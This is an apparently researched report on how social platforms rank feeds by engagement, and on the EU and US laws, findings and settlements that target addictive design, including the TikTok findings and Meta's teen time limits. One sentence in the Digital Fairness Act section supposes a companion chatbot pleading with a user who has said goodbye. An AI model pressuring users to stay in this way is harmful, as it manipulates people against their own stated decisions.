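If the company makes the second feed slightly more moreish, so that p is 83%, her visits grow to 9.9 posts. At 84% she would be better off never opening the app, so she quits. Until then, the company's figures only improve. The model also assumes that she correctly foresees what she will lose by visiting. A user who never connected her bad evenings with the app would not quit, so the company would not get even that warning.

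Longer visits can also mean that the posts are less helpful. Someone who wants to pair headphones with a phone may watch four poor videos when one good one would have been enough.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat a reminder to take a break as a post with little value and little pull. Suppose one in ten posts on the second feed became a reminder that had no value or pull and didn't change the user's wish for more posts. Her visits would shrink from 9 items to about 8.1, but her net value would rise from 1 to about 1.9. On the first feed, the same reminders would lengthen her visits to 9.7 items and lower her net value to 6.3. A team that judged reminders by the length of visits would wrongly add them to the first feed and leave them out of the second.

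Engagement is a good guide to what benefits users if no post strongly tempts them to keep scrolling and all posts are about equally valuable. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform can mistakenly rely on engagement when these conditions don't hold, even though it has no advertisers and wants only to benefit its users. Changing how platforms make money therefore might not correct the mistake, though the researchers don't deny that the pursuit of profit may add to the problem.

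### What a two-week test rewards

Company leaders may not want engagement for its own sake. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that they care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to get it. People with long experience working in and studying large platforms similarly argue in Lawfare that a company has to look after the health of its platform if it wants to last.

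Platform leaders don't make most ranking decisions. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. A team may have goals for the next 6 to 12 months, but staff typically decide whether to release a change after testing it for one or two weeks. According to Cunningham, teams get short-term engagement targets mainly because engagement is easier to measure than retention.

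Moehring and colleagues add that pay and recognition may depend on hitting such targets within a few quarters. Finding out whether a change keeps people on the platform for a year takes a year, and by then the platform may have made hundreds of other changes. A change that will eventually help can look like a failure at first, so a manager who continues the test takes a risk.

Engagement is also much easier to collect than people's opinions. Every user produces it whenever they use the platform, while few answer surveys. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. By a common rule of thumb, a test needs about 6,400 survey answers in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and 160,000 to detect one of 0.01. Large platforms may run tens of thousands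 of tests a year.

Long tests also have problems. If engineers stop retraining the models that serve the comparison group, its feed grows stale, and the new design will look better than it is. Tests of viewers also miss the effect on people who post. Cunningham thinks Facebook lost many good creators partly because it let copied material spread, and a test on a few viewers wouldn't have detected the loss.

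Platforms keep ranking by engagement partly because it lets them say that they take no political side. Facebook drew criticism in 2016 for using human judgement to choose "trending" topics, and it then replaced many projects that relied on such judgement with automatic systems. Cunningham writes that in 2020 the company told News Feed engineers to avoid words such as "trust" and "quality" and to speak only of what users prefer.

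None of these habits depends on advertising. Netflix also judges its tests partly by viewing time. Moehring and colleagues argue that advertising makes the short-term focus worse, because investors want to see an ad-funded business grow every quarter.

### Quality scores and slow gains

A quality score rates a post regardless of who sees it. Human raters, software or simple rules might mark a post down for a misleading headline, copied material or a link to a page stuffed with ads. Such posts often draw many clicks and then disappoint readers. Cunningham compares ranking by clicks to selling apples by looks alone, which would leave shops full of beautiful, bland apples.

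Two experiments described by Cunningham and colleagues show how long the benefits of quality can take to appear. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it considered "trashy", such as tabloid-style videos. Three weeks later, people were spending 0.5% less time watching, but by three months they were watching more than a comparison group. Facebook removed many of the quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

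A two-week test would probably have led both companies to the wrong decision. The YouTube figures come from one of its own executives, who had reason to make the company look good, but the Facebook result supports the same conclusion.

Facebook found a similar delay with notifications. Its data scientists, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), ran a year-long test in which some users received only a few. These users' activity fell at first but gradually recovered, and by the end of the year they were more satisfied and used Facebook more than those who received the usual number. Instagram avoided the early loss. According to Meta (2022), it began choosing notifications by whether they would cause extra activity, instead of by how likely people were to click on them. It sent far fewer and saw no decline in engagement.

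Cunningham shows mathematically why a company that cared only about retention should still give weight to quality. Suppose that, across posts, engagement has a correlation of a with retention, quality has a correlation of b with retention, and engagement and quality have a correlation of c with each other. If all three follow bell curves and share a common scale, the best estimate of how much a post helps to keep a user is

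[(a − bc) × engagement + (b − ac) × quality] ÷ (1 − c²)

Suppose engagement has a correlation of 0.3 with retention (a) and −0.4 with quality (c), so that engaging posts tend to be of lower quality. Even if quality has no correlation with retention by itself (b = 0), it gets a weight of 0.14 in predicting retention, against 0.36 for engagement. This is because, when two posts are equally likely to get a click, the lower-quality one probably owes more of its appeal to tricks that don't bring people back.

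### Asking people what they want

A survey about a single post might ask whether it was worth the user's time. Unlike clicks, the answers can come from a random sample of people and posts. Platforms then train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys. One reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between its predictions and the actual answers, so the signal is weak for any one post.

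Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. "Worth your time" is a low standard, and people give almost everything four or five out of five. Cunningham adds that people often call misinformation "informative". Still, when Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Several platforms at the workshop said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

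In a later test at Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users how likely they were to return to the platform to see more posts like the one they had just been shown (*Retentive Relevance*, 2026). They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Adding these answers to a model that predicted whether a user would come back the next day raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers to the "worth your time" question didn't improve it.

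Meta then used predicted answers to move some videos up and others down, and tested the result for 14 days:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | Up 0.03% |
| Likes | Up 0.17% |
| Reported content | Down 1.4% |
| "Not interested" responses | Down 2.6% |

The 0.03% rise in sessions is tiny and only just distinguishable from zero, though across a billion sessions it would mean 300,000 more. A platform can therefore reduce unwanted content without losing use, at least for two weeks. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't establish longer-run value to users. They also asked people whether they would come back, not whether they would be glad they did, so someone who can't stop watching could still answer "very likely".

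Users can also state their wishes through controls, such as a button to see less of something, but few people use them. According to an internal Meta document cited by Cunningham and colleagues, 0.72% of Instagram users hid like counts when they had to choose to, while 35% left them hidden when Instagram hid them by default. Defaults clearly matter, but most people in the second group turned the counts back on.

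Even rare complaints can improve the feed for everyone. Facebook users gave negative feedback about 0.5% as often as positive reactions. When the company trained a model on signals such as clicks on the "X" in the corner of a post, "worth your time" scores rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% less common. But platforms have to guard against people who report posts only to silence an opponent.

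### Posts that both sides like

Another approach, called bridging, favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 30% of Democrats and 2% of Republicans would like one post, while 12% of each party would like another. If the parties are the same size, a feed that ranks by total likes would put the first post on top, with 16% against 12%. A bridging feed could instead rank each post by the percentage of likes in whichever party likes it less, which would put the second post on top, with 12% against 2%.

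Facebook found in 2020 that comments that drew engagement from across the political spectrum tended to be of much higher quality, according to Cunningham and colleagues. X uses the same idea to choose which user-written notes to display beneath misleading posts. Whole feeds that work this way are rare. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the examples of Dailymotion, a video site that in 2023 announced a feed that includes opposing opinions, and Sparkable, a small non-profit network.

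One feed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, tested on 1,433 people, replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both average Republicans and average Democrats would value. Stray and colleagues found no clear reduction in hostility between the parties from this feed alone. People spent less time on X, but their time on Facebook and Reddit didn't clearly change. Because the feed used predicted approval, the test doesn't show what would happen if a platform used real approval from both sides.

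Two of the other four feeds clearly reduced hostility. Ranking constructive posts higher and insulting ones lower reduced measured hostility by 0.042 standard deviations, and adding news from reliable outlets reduced it by 0.044. Only the first did so without clearly worsening people's experience of the platforms. Ranking constructive posts higher without ranking insulting ones lower had no clear effect on hostility.

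Stray and colleagues expect these effects to last because industry experience suggests people adjust to a new ranking in about three months, and the experiment ran for up to twice that long. But they didn't measure whether people were still using the platforms a year later.

### Keeping people or keeping their minutes

If better ranking keeps more users in the long run, companies are harming themselves by measuring too soon, and longer tests should help. If it loses them, profit and welfare really do conflict. The published cases fall on both sides:

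| Change | Early effect on use | Later effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube lowers "trashy" videos | Down 0.5% after three weeks | Higher after three months |
| Facebook removes quality terms | Up about 0.4% after a month | Lower after two years |
| Facebook sends fewer notifications | Lower at first | Higher after a year |
| Facebook makes the feed mostly chronological (2018) | Down 3% after ten days | Still falling when the test ended |
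| Facebook and Instagram make the feed chronological (2020) | Not reported separately | Down 20% and 10% on average over three months |
| Twitter keeps some users on a chronological feed from 2016 | Not reported | Down about 38% in a study published in 2022 |

The first three cases support the view that short-term measurement is at fault. Use of the chronological feeds fell a lot and didn't recover, but this is poor evidence that good feeds lose users, because the chronological feeds weren't clearly better for users. In the 2020 tests, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Twitter, people with the chronological feed saw mildly abusive tweets about 8% more often.

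Better evidence of a real conflict comes from what Cunningham calls "sensitive" content, which includes abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. Clickbait disappoints the people who click on it, but many people enjoy nasty posts about their opponents and return to see more. Cunningham reports that showing less of this content often reduces retention. Platforms still show less of it, partly out of principle and partly to avoid trouble with advertisers, app stores and regulators.

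His evidence is mostly inside knowledge. The only public study he lists for the claim is an early version of the experiment that hid toxic posts, and he found its results odd. His formal summary puts the link between sensitive content and retention at zero. He also estimates that effects on retention are typically around 0.1% or less, so the conflict may be real but quite small. Instagram's growth team did expect to lose users if teenagers had private accounts, though that was a forecast.

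It is harder to tell whether a platform would gain from reducing compulsive use, because the change can keep people on the service while cutting the time they spend there. If the second feed in the earlier example stopped appealing to the user's impulsive self, she would see five posts a visit instead of nine, and her net value would rise from 1 to 5. She would be much less likely to leave, which would benefit a service with a flat monthly fee. A service that sold an ad with every post would lose 44% of its income from each visit, so it might well prefer that she keep seeing nine.

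Better long-term data wouldn't necessarily lead a platform to stop ranking by engagement. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform that maximises use and knows exactly when people will quit stops just short of that point. If a user would quit a feed that hooks her 84% of the time, the platform chooses one that hooks her 83% of the time, which leaves her barely better off than if she had never opened the app.

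## What do European rules require platforms to change?

A platform that earns the most by pushing users almost to the point of quitting has no commercial reason to stop earlier, and the European Union is trying to give it a legal reason. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can already challenge the design of a large platform's feed under the Digital Services Act (DSA). In autumn 2026, it proposed two more laws that deal directly with addictive features.

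European rules mostly leave companies free to make money as they like. They regulate features such as autoplay, regardless of whether the company sells advertising, subscriptions or game currency. Yet in May 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, blamed the risks to children on "business models that treat our children's attention as a commodity", Malay Mail (2026) reports.

| Law | Services covered | Main demands on design | Status |
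|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Online platforms, with extra duties for the largest | Assess the risks of a design and reduce them | In force |
| KIDS Act | Social networks, video-sharing platforms, games, app stores and chatbots | Safer design for everyone not shown to be an adult | Proposed on 17 September 2026 |
| Digital Fairness Act | Any business that deals with consumers | No deceptive interfaces, an off switch for addictive features, and limits on in-game spending | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |

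### Duties under the Digital Services Act

Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each company must assess the serious risks its service creates, including risks to minors and to people's wellbeing, and consider how its recommendation system contributes to them. It must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce those risks.

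Neither article bans infinite scroll or any other feature. The law can therefore cover designs invented after it passed, but the Commission has to show, one company at a time, that an assessment or a safeguard was inadequate.

Article 38 more specifically requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed would qualify, and so would a list of the most-watched videos in France, even though it ranks by engagement. Platforms can keep the profiled feed as the default, so Article 38 mostly helps people who look for an alternative.

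Article 28 requires all but the smallest platforms to provide a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. In July 2025 the Commission published more than 60 pages of guidelines on what this means (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). Their recommendations, which aren't legally binding, include making minors' accounts private by default and turning off features that can contribute to excessive use.

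The Commission's quickest success in changing a platform's design involved TikTok Lite, a smaller version of the app that TikTok released in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, and could exchange them for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The Commission opened proceedings that month, and TikTok soon suspended the rewards. In August 2024 it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU and not to replace them with a similar scheme. TikTok was spending money on the rewards in the short term to get people to use the app, though it may have hoped to earn it back through advertising.

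### The findings against TikTok

A broader investigation of TikTok has taken much longer. The Commission opened it on 19 February 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings in 2026. These are formal accusations, which TikTok can answer after inspecting the evidence. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, depending on factors such as the breach's severity and duration, as IT-Online explains.

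The February findings concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing. The Commission also judged TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users could easily dismiss them, and said parental controls took time and skill to set up. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* lists changes the Commission wanted, such as disabling infinite scroll and adding effective breaks.

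A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless". Edward Taelman, a partner at the law firm Crowell & Moring, said the Commission was in effect telling TikTok to design a less "attractive" app. That seems a fair description. An effective break will reduce the time some people spend on TikTok, so the company is unlikely to introduce one unless it has to.

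In July the Commission issued findings on TikTok's protection of minors' accounts, and on 6 November it addressed how TikTok chooses videos. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendation system.

A "rabbit hole" here is a long run of similar videos that a user's own behaviour helps to produce. If a girl watches a weight-loss video to the end, the system treats this as interest and recommends more. The investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including the "what I eat in a day" genre. The Commission argues that hundreds of such videos can damage someone's mental health, even if one may be harmless. Removing illegal or rule-breaking videos therefore doesn't answer the charge.

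The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. It didn't examine the exact algorithm, which officials said they didn't need. They kept their testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming the tests. This is sensible, but it means outsiders can't yet judge how closely the 20,000 videos resemble what ordinary users see.

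According to the Commission, TikTok's safeguards don't work. Refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" eventually stops having an effect. The Commission also found that "dispersion" techniques, which are meant to break up runs of similar videos, are ineffective. TikTok withheld this kind of safeguard from a control group in the United States.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines TikTok's own 2025 risk assessment, in which the company accepted that repeated exposure to what it calls "Concentrated Content" may harm wellbeing even if every video follows the rules. TikTok rated the risk as medium-high before accounting for its safeguards and medium after. But the same rating also covered extended use, dangerous challenges and users comparing themselves with others, so it gives little information about rabbit holes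 in particular.

Isola points out that TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on the removal of videos that broke its rules. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so those figures can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok also didn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates, which matters because a rule against showing three sad videos in a row would still allow two-thirds of a feed to be sad.

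The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want, instead of on signals such as how long they watch. An official told journalists that the case was "addressing a business model" built primarily on user engagement. That complaint would apply equally to a service that used engagement to sell gifts or subscriptions.

TikTok disputes the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). Neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes its global revenue, so the largest possible fine is unknown. The case was still at the preliminary stage in November.

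The Commission has also been investigating Meta since May 2024, partly over compulsive use and rabbit holes. According to Galissaire, it preliminarily found in April 2026 that Meta had failed to adequately assess and reduce the risk of children under 13 using Instagram and Facebook. That finding does not cover how the platforms rank posts. When officials announced the November case against TikTok, they acknowledged that other platforms also push users into rabbit holes, but declined to discuss those platforms.

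### Children's feeds under the KIDS Act

The November case is closely connected to the proposed KIDS Act (Keeping Internet Digital Spaces Accountable and Trustworthy). Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation directly inspired one of the Act's provisions, which would bar platforms from choosing what to show children based "solely" on engagement signals.

The word "solely" could make a large difference. Suppose a hypothetical 16-year-old has told an app that she wants more football and less dieting. The app predicts that she would watch a dieting video for 40 seconds and a football video for 25. It scores each video by multiplying her stated preference (−1 for dieting, +1 for football) by a weight that the company chooses, then adding the predicted seconds.

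| Weight on her stated preference | Dieting video | Football video | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 25 | Dieting |
| 1 | 39 | 26 | Dieting |
| 10 | 30 | 35 | Football |

A ban on relying solely on engagement would rule out a weight of zero. Read literally, it would still allow a weight of one, which leaves the dieting video on top. The football video ranks first only if the weight is above 7.5. To guarantee any change in the feed, regulators would have to look at the weights or at what the feed shows.

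*EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts* (Rijo, 2026) describes a stricter rule that requires recommendation systems to stop using implicit engagement signals, such as viewing time, for minors. Platforms would have to find out what teenagers want in some other way, which may be difficult because few people use the controls that apps already offer.

The proposal also covers features that prolong use. Article 9 would bar social networks and video-sharing platforms from operating in ways "intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors", in Galissaire's words. Examples include autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications designed to pull minors back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and features that take benefits away from users who don't return regularly. Because the test includes designs that are likely to have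 this effect, regulators wouldn't have to prove what a company's managers intended.

Other provisions would apply to online games, app stores, AI companions and general chatbots. Many of these services earn their money from purchases or subscriptions, and much of the DSA doesn't apply to them. The proposal would exempt non-profit encyclopedias, educational and scientific repositories, open-source platforms and government services, according to Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act*. It also doesn't cover messaging services. Dreyer finds this notable because much of the risk from strangers arises there.

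Platforms would have to apply the protections to every user unless an age check had shown that the user was over 18. An adult who refused a check would get the same protected feed as a teenager. Children would not lose the protections by lying about their age, but platforms would have a strong reason to check as many adults as possible, since they could then return those adults to the ordinary feed.

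The proposal sets age limits as well:

| Age | Access to social networks and video-sharing platforms |
|---|---|
| Under 13 | No account of their own; limited access to child-friendly video services through a parent |
| 13 and 14 | A restricted "mini account" set up by a parent, for at most an hour a day |
| 15 to 17 | Their own account, with the design protections |

Dreyer notes that the account limit would apply to services with certain risky features, including recommendations based on profiling, and that every large platform now has at least one such feature. A service could in principle avoid the limit by removing them all, but few are likely to do so because platforms gain so much from personalisation.

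None of this will become law until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it, according to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026). Parliament seems receptive to strict rules. In 2025 its members called for a minimum age of 16 and a ban on engagement-based recommendations to minors, according to the European Parliament's *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

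### Consumer law for time as well as money

The Digital Fairness Act would extend some protection to adults. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices, which forbids businesses from misleading or pressuring consumers into transactions. The new text makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). A company could therefore break consumer law by manipulating people into watching for another hour, even if they paid nothing.

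Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) compares this with Article 25 of the DSA, which has similar wording but covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already governs. The new ban would apply to every business with an online interface, regardless of its business model.

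A blacklist would prohibit ten deceptive designs in all circumstances, and the Commission could add more. The ten include fake notifications, deliberately complicated ways to refuse, and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Regulators might be able to use the ban on repeated attempts against a companion chatbot that pleads with a user who has said goodbye, if leaving a chat counts as such a decision.

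Two articles cover services that make money from purchases. Article 14 would require sellers to show the real-money value of anything priced in a virtual currency that users buy. TikTok would presumably have to display a price of about $300 beside its 29,999-coin lion. Products aimed at minors, or known to have them as users, would have to turn the currency off by default for minors until a parent approved it. That could considerably affect Roblox, which has many young players.

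Article 15 covers loot boxes, which are virtual packages with random contents that players buy in the hope of a rare prize. It would ban companies from selling them to minors. Adults could turn them off, and would see a box's possible contents and the odds of getting them, according to Meineck (2026) in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*.

Published odds can still mislead people who don't do the arithmetic. If a €2 box has a 1% chance of containing a certain sword, players need an average of 100 boxes, or €200, to get one. But about 37% of players who spend €200 still won't have it, because each box has the same 1% chance as the last. Meineck objects that companies could keep selling loot boxes to vulnerable adults, even though another article protects some of these adults from harmful personalised prices.

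Article 12 of the proposal would ban ads based on profiling if a business knows with reasonable certainty that the viewer is a minor, or if the profiling uses sensitive data, such as data on health or sexual orientation. Other personalised advertising could continue. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue for certain cross-border breaches. Parliament and the member states have yet to take a position, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force.

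### Who has to turn the feature off?

Article 17 covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using an app many days in a row, and certain interactions with AI. For adults, it mainly requires companies to let them turn these features off.

The Commission considered having companies turn such features off by default for everyone. In its public consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to be able to opt in to them. The Commission decided against turning them off by default partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience, according to Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights. She argues that the proposal leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to hold their attention.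 Meineck warns that the switches could become as tiresome as cookie banners, and Ströbele Romero (2026) gives the same warning in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*.

Whether autoplay is on or off by default could matter a great deal. On Instagram, about 0.7% of users hid like counts when they had to choose to, but 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. If people responded to autoplay settings in the same way, and those without autoplay spent 20% less time on an app, an off switch would reduce total use by about 0.1%, while turning autoplay off by default would reduce it by 7%. The few who used the switch might be the ones who needed it most, but people with a strong habit may also be the least likely to look for it.

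The Commission's choice also fits poorly with its case against TikTok, where it criticised safeguards that depend on effort from users and parents. An off switch should still work better than a reminder, because people need to use it only once. The concern about users' experience has some basis, since about half of the Netflix viewers who tried turning autoplay off planned to turn it back on. The concern about business models is harder to reconcile with von der Leyen's criticism of them.

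Domínguez de Olazábal also says that some addictive features might already be unlawful under the general ban on manipulative design, and she worries that companies could use an off switch as a defence. She wants lawmakers to clarify how the two rules fit together.

### What counts as excessive, and under which law?

*From Buzzword to Legal Category* notes that the two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo (2026)). The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, considers the category made up. Its head of European technology policy, Patrick Grady, says that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction. He adds that books and television might also qualify as addictive if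 the test is whether a product leads to "compulsive" or "excessive" use (ITIF (2026)).

Researchers disagree about whether heavy use is an addiction, but a law can restrict a feature without diagnosing anyone, as with TikTok Lite's rewards. Grady's point about "excessive" is stronger, because a regulator can't tell from hours of use alone whether someone wanted to stop. Lists of specific features give companies clearer guidance, though someone will still have to decide what makes a break in a feed "meaningful".

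Apple, Google, TikTok and others also argued in the consultation on the Digital Fairness Act that existing EU laws already address the harms. The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports this argument and grants that it has "surface appeal". Galissaire notes that the KIDS Act would largely rely on the enforcement systems of the DSA and the AI Act instead of creating its own, but adds that coordination would matter more because the same feature could fall under all three laws and possibly consumer law. A company might still have to satisfy both a platform regulator and a consumer authority about the same autoplay button.

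The objection is strongest for large social networks. The DSA already covers a 16-year-old's TikTok feed, and both proposals would add to TikTok's duties. The objection is much weaker for services that earn their money from fees and purchases. Netflix isn't an online platform under the DSA, because it doesn't publish users' posts, and the KIDS Act wouldn't protect an adult watching it. Of the three laws, only the Digital Fairness Act would give that viewer a right to turn autoplay off.

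## What have American courts and states required?

American limits on feed design have come mostly from lawsuits rather than a general law like the DSA. In March 2026, juries in California and New Mexico found against Meta. In August, Meta agreed with 47 states to cut teenagers off after two hours a day. Neither the verdicts nor the agreement forces Meta to stop ranking posts by engagement.

### Suing over the product instead of the posts

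Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, shields websites from liability for what their users post. If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote it but not Facebook. The same rule would defeat most lawsuits against a website claiming that a particular dieting video made a girl ill.

Plaintiffs have found two ways around Section 230. One is to sue over the product's design, arguing that infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and recommendations do harm of their own. The other is to sue over what the company said. If Meta misleads parents about Instagram's safety, the misleading words are Meta's, so Section 230 doesn't cover them. But a company that loses a deception case could in principle keep its design and describe it more honestly.

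### The March verdicts

The Los Angeles case was a bellwether, a test case that helps both sides judge what similar claims are worth. A young woman said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this damaged her mental health. Snap and TikTok settled just before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as the only defendants, according to Atkins (2026) in *TikTok Cuts Deal As 1st Social Media Bellwether Trial Begins*.

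The jury's central question was whether the companies had harmed her by designing their services to be addictive. On 25 March it found both liable and awarded $6 million in total. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and by 10 July Meta had appealed (AP, 2026).

Meta took in $6 million about every 16 minutes in 2025, so this award alone gives it little reason to change. But EPIC, a privacy group, counts thousands of similar lawsuits by individuals and school districts. If 2,000 of them ended the same way, the awards would total $12 billion. The four companies settled the first federal school district case in May, and the campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) said then that the next one, brought by a district in Tucson, would start in January 2027.

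New Mexico's case relied on consumer protection law. The state accused Meta of creating a "breeding ground" for predators and of hiding what it knew about addiction and other harms, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. On 24 March the jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, which implies 75,000 violations at the state's maximum of $5,000 each.

In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, then found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing factor" in a mental health crisis among the state's young people. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). He also told Meta to stop under-18s from using Facebook and Instagram for more than 90 hours a month (MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*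 (2026)). That averages three hours a day, but a teenager could still spend nine hours a day on the apps for ten days.

New Mexico had also asked for changes to Meta's recommendation systems. Judge Biedscheid blamed the platforms for serious harm but refused to order these changes, because doing so might conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Meta said it would appeal the ruling.

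### What Meta and TikTok agreed to

Meta's largest settlement ended a federal trial in Oakland, California, in the trial's second week. The states suing Meta had accused it of designing features to addict children, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting data on children under 13. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, had testified that the company put profit before safety by focusing on how often and how long people used its products. He also said that Meta earns nothing from people who put the app down (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

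Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on 26 August, the day the states announced it. Meta denies the allegations and admits no liability. *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (PPC Land, 2026) details the terms. A month later, TikTok settled a lawsuit by Alabama on similar terms (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*).

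| Rule for users under 18 | Meta, in 47 states | TikTok, in Alabama |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | Two hours |
| Night block | Midnight to 6am | Midnight to 6am |
| Interruptions | A notice after 15 minutes of continuous use; pauses at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Pauses after 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes |
| Push notifications | Off from 10pm to 7am, and from 8am to 3pm on school-year weekdays | No rule reported |
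| Like counts | Hidden | No rule reported |
| Cosmetic surgery filters | Banned | Banned |
| Feed without personalisation | Optional | Optional |

A supervising parent can loosen Meta's two-hour daily limit, though officials called it a "hard cap", and can also bring back like counts. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the limit. When a teenager reaches it, Meta is not allowed to suggest a long video or a chat instead.

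The cap removes Meta's reason to keep a teenager scrolling into a third hour, but the company still gains from increasing her use within the first two. If a girl would otherwise spend 70 minutes a day on Instagram, Meta benefits from stretching that to 110. It may also gain from steering her towards longer videos early in the evening, since they don't count towards the cap.

The agreement changes little about ranking. Meta must let teenagers choose a home feed that shows only accounts they follow, newest first, but it can keep ranking everyone else's feed as before. Few people use optional settings, as Instagram found when it let users hide like counts. More should use this one, because Meta has to offer it to each new teenage user within ten days and then every 90 days, unless the user turns the reminders off. Meta can't preselect an answer. Parents who supervise an account can also impose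 the chronological feed and keep autoplay off.

Accounts of TikTok's deal differ on this point. Mallon (2026), in *Alabama teens getting their own version of TikTok under sweeping $100M deal*, reports that the deal ends the personalised "For You" page for the state's teenagers, which would go much further than Meta's agreement. Huamani describes the change as an option teenagers can select, which is more likely because the other terms closely follow Meta's.

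All these protections depend on identifying users under 18, because teenagers wrongly classed as adults could keep the adult version. Within a year, age checks that Meta licenses from another company must misclassify as adults no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds and 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds. The initial limits for checks that Meta builds itself are 14% and 7%. If Meta hasn't assessed someone's age within 14 days of their joining, it must treat them as a teenager.

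The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) objects that Meta will run these checks itself, despite having a commercial interest in the results. Accredited outside testers must examine each method every year, which partly addresses the objection. The campaign group's larger complaint is that Meta can keep selling young people's attention to advertisers.

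### A settlement that depends on rivals

Press reports give different totals for Meta's payments because part of the money depends on what other companies do. PPC Land adds up the agreement's schedules and gets $17.21 billion, of which $12.19 billion is guaranteed over ten years and $5.02 billion may never fall due. Meta puts the total at about $18 billion. The difference between those totals is probably due to Texas's separate settlement of more than $1 billion, which is reported in JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Even the full $17.21 billion averages less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year.

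Meta owes the extra $5.02 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all accept equivalent limits on teenagers' time, and the most profitable of them also pay comparable sums. If the three adopt the limits, with equally strict age checks and years of independent audits, Meta's own limits for teenagers tighten to an hour a day on each of its apps, with a night block from 10pm to 7am. Otherwise, Meta's time limits last only about five years.

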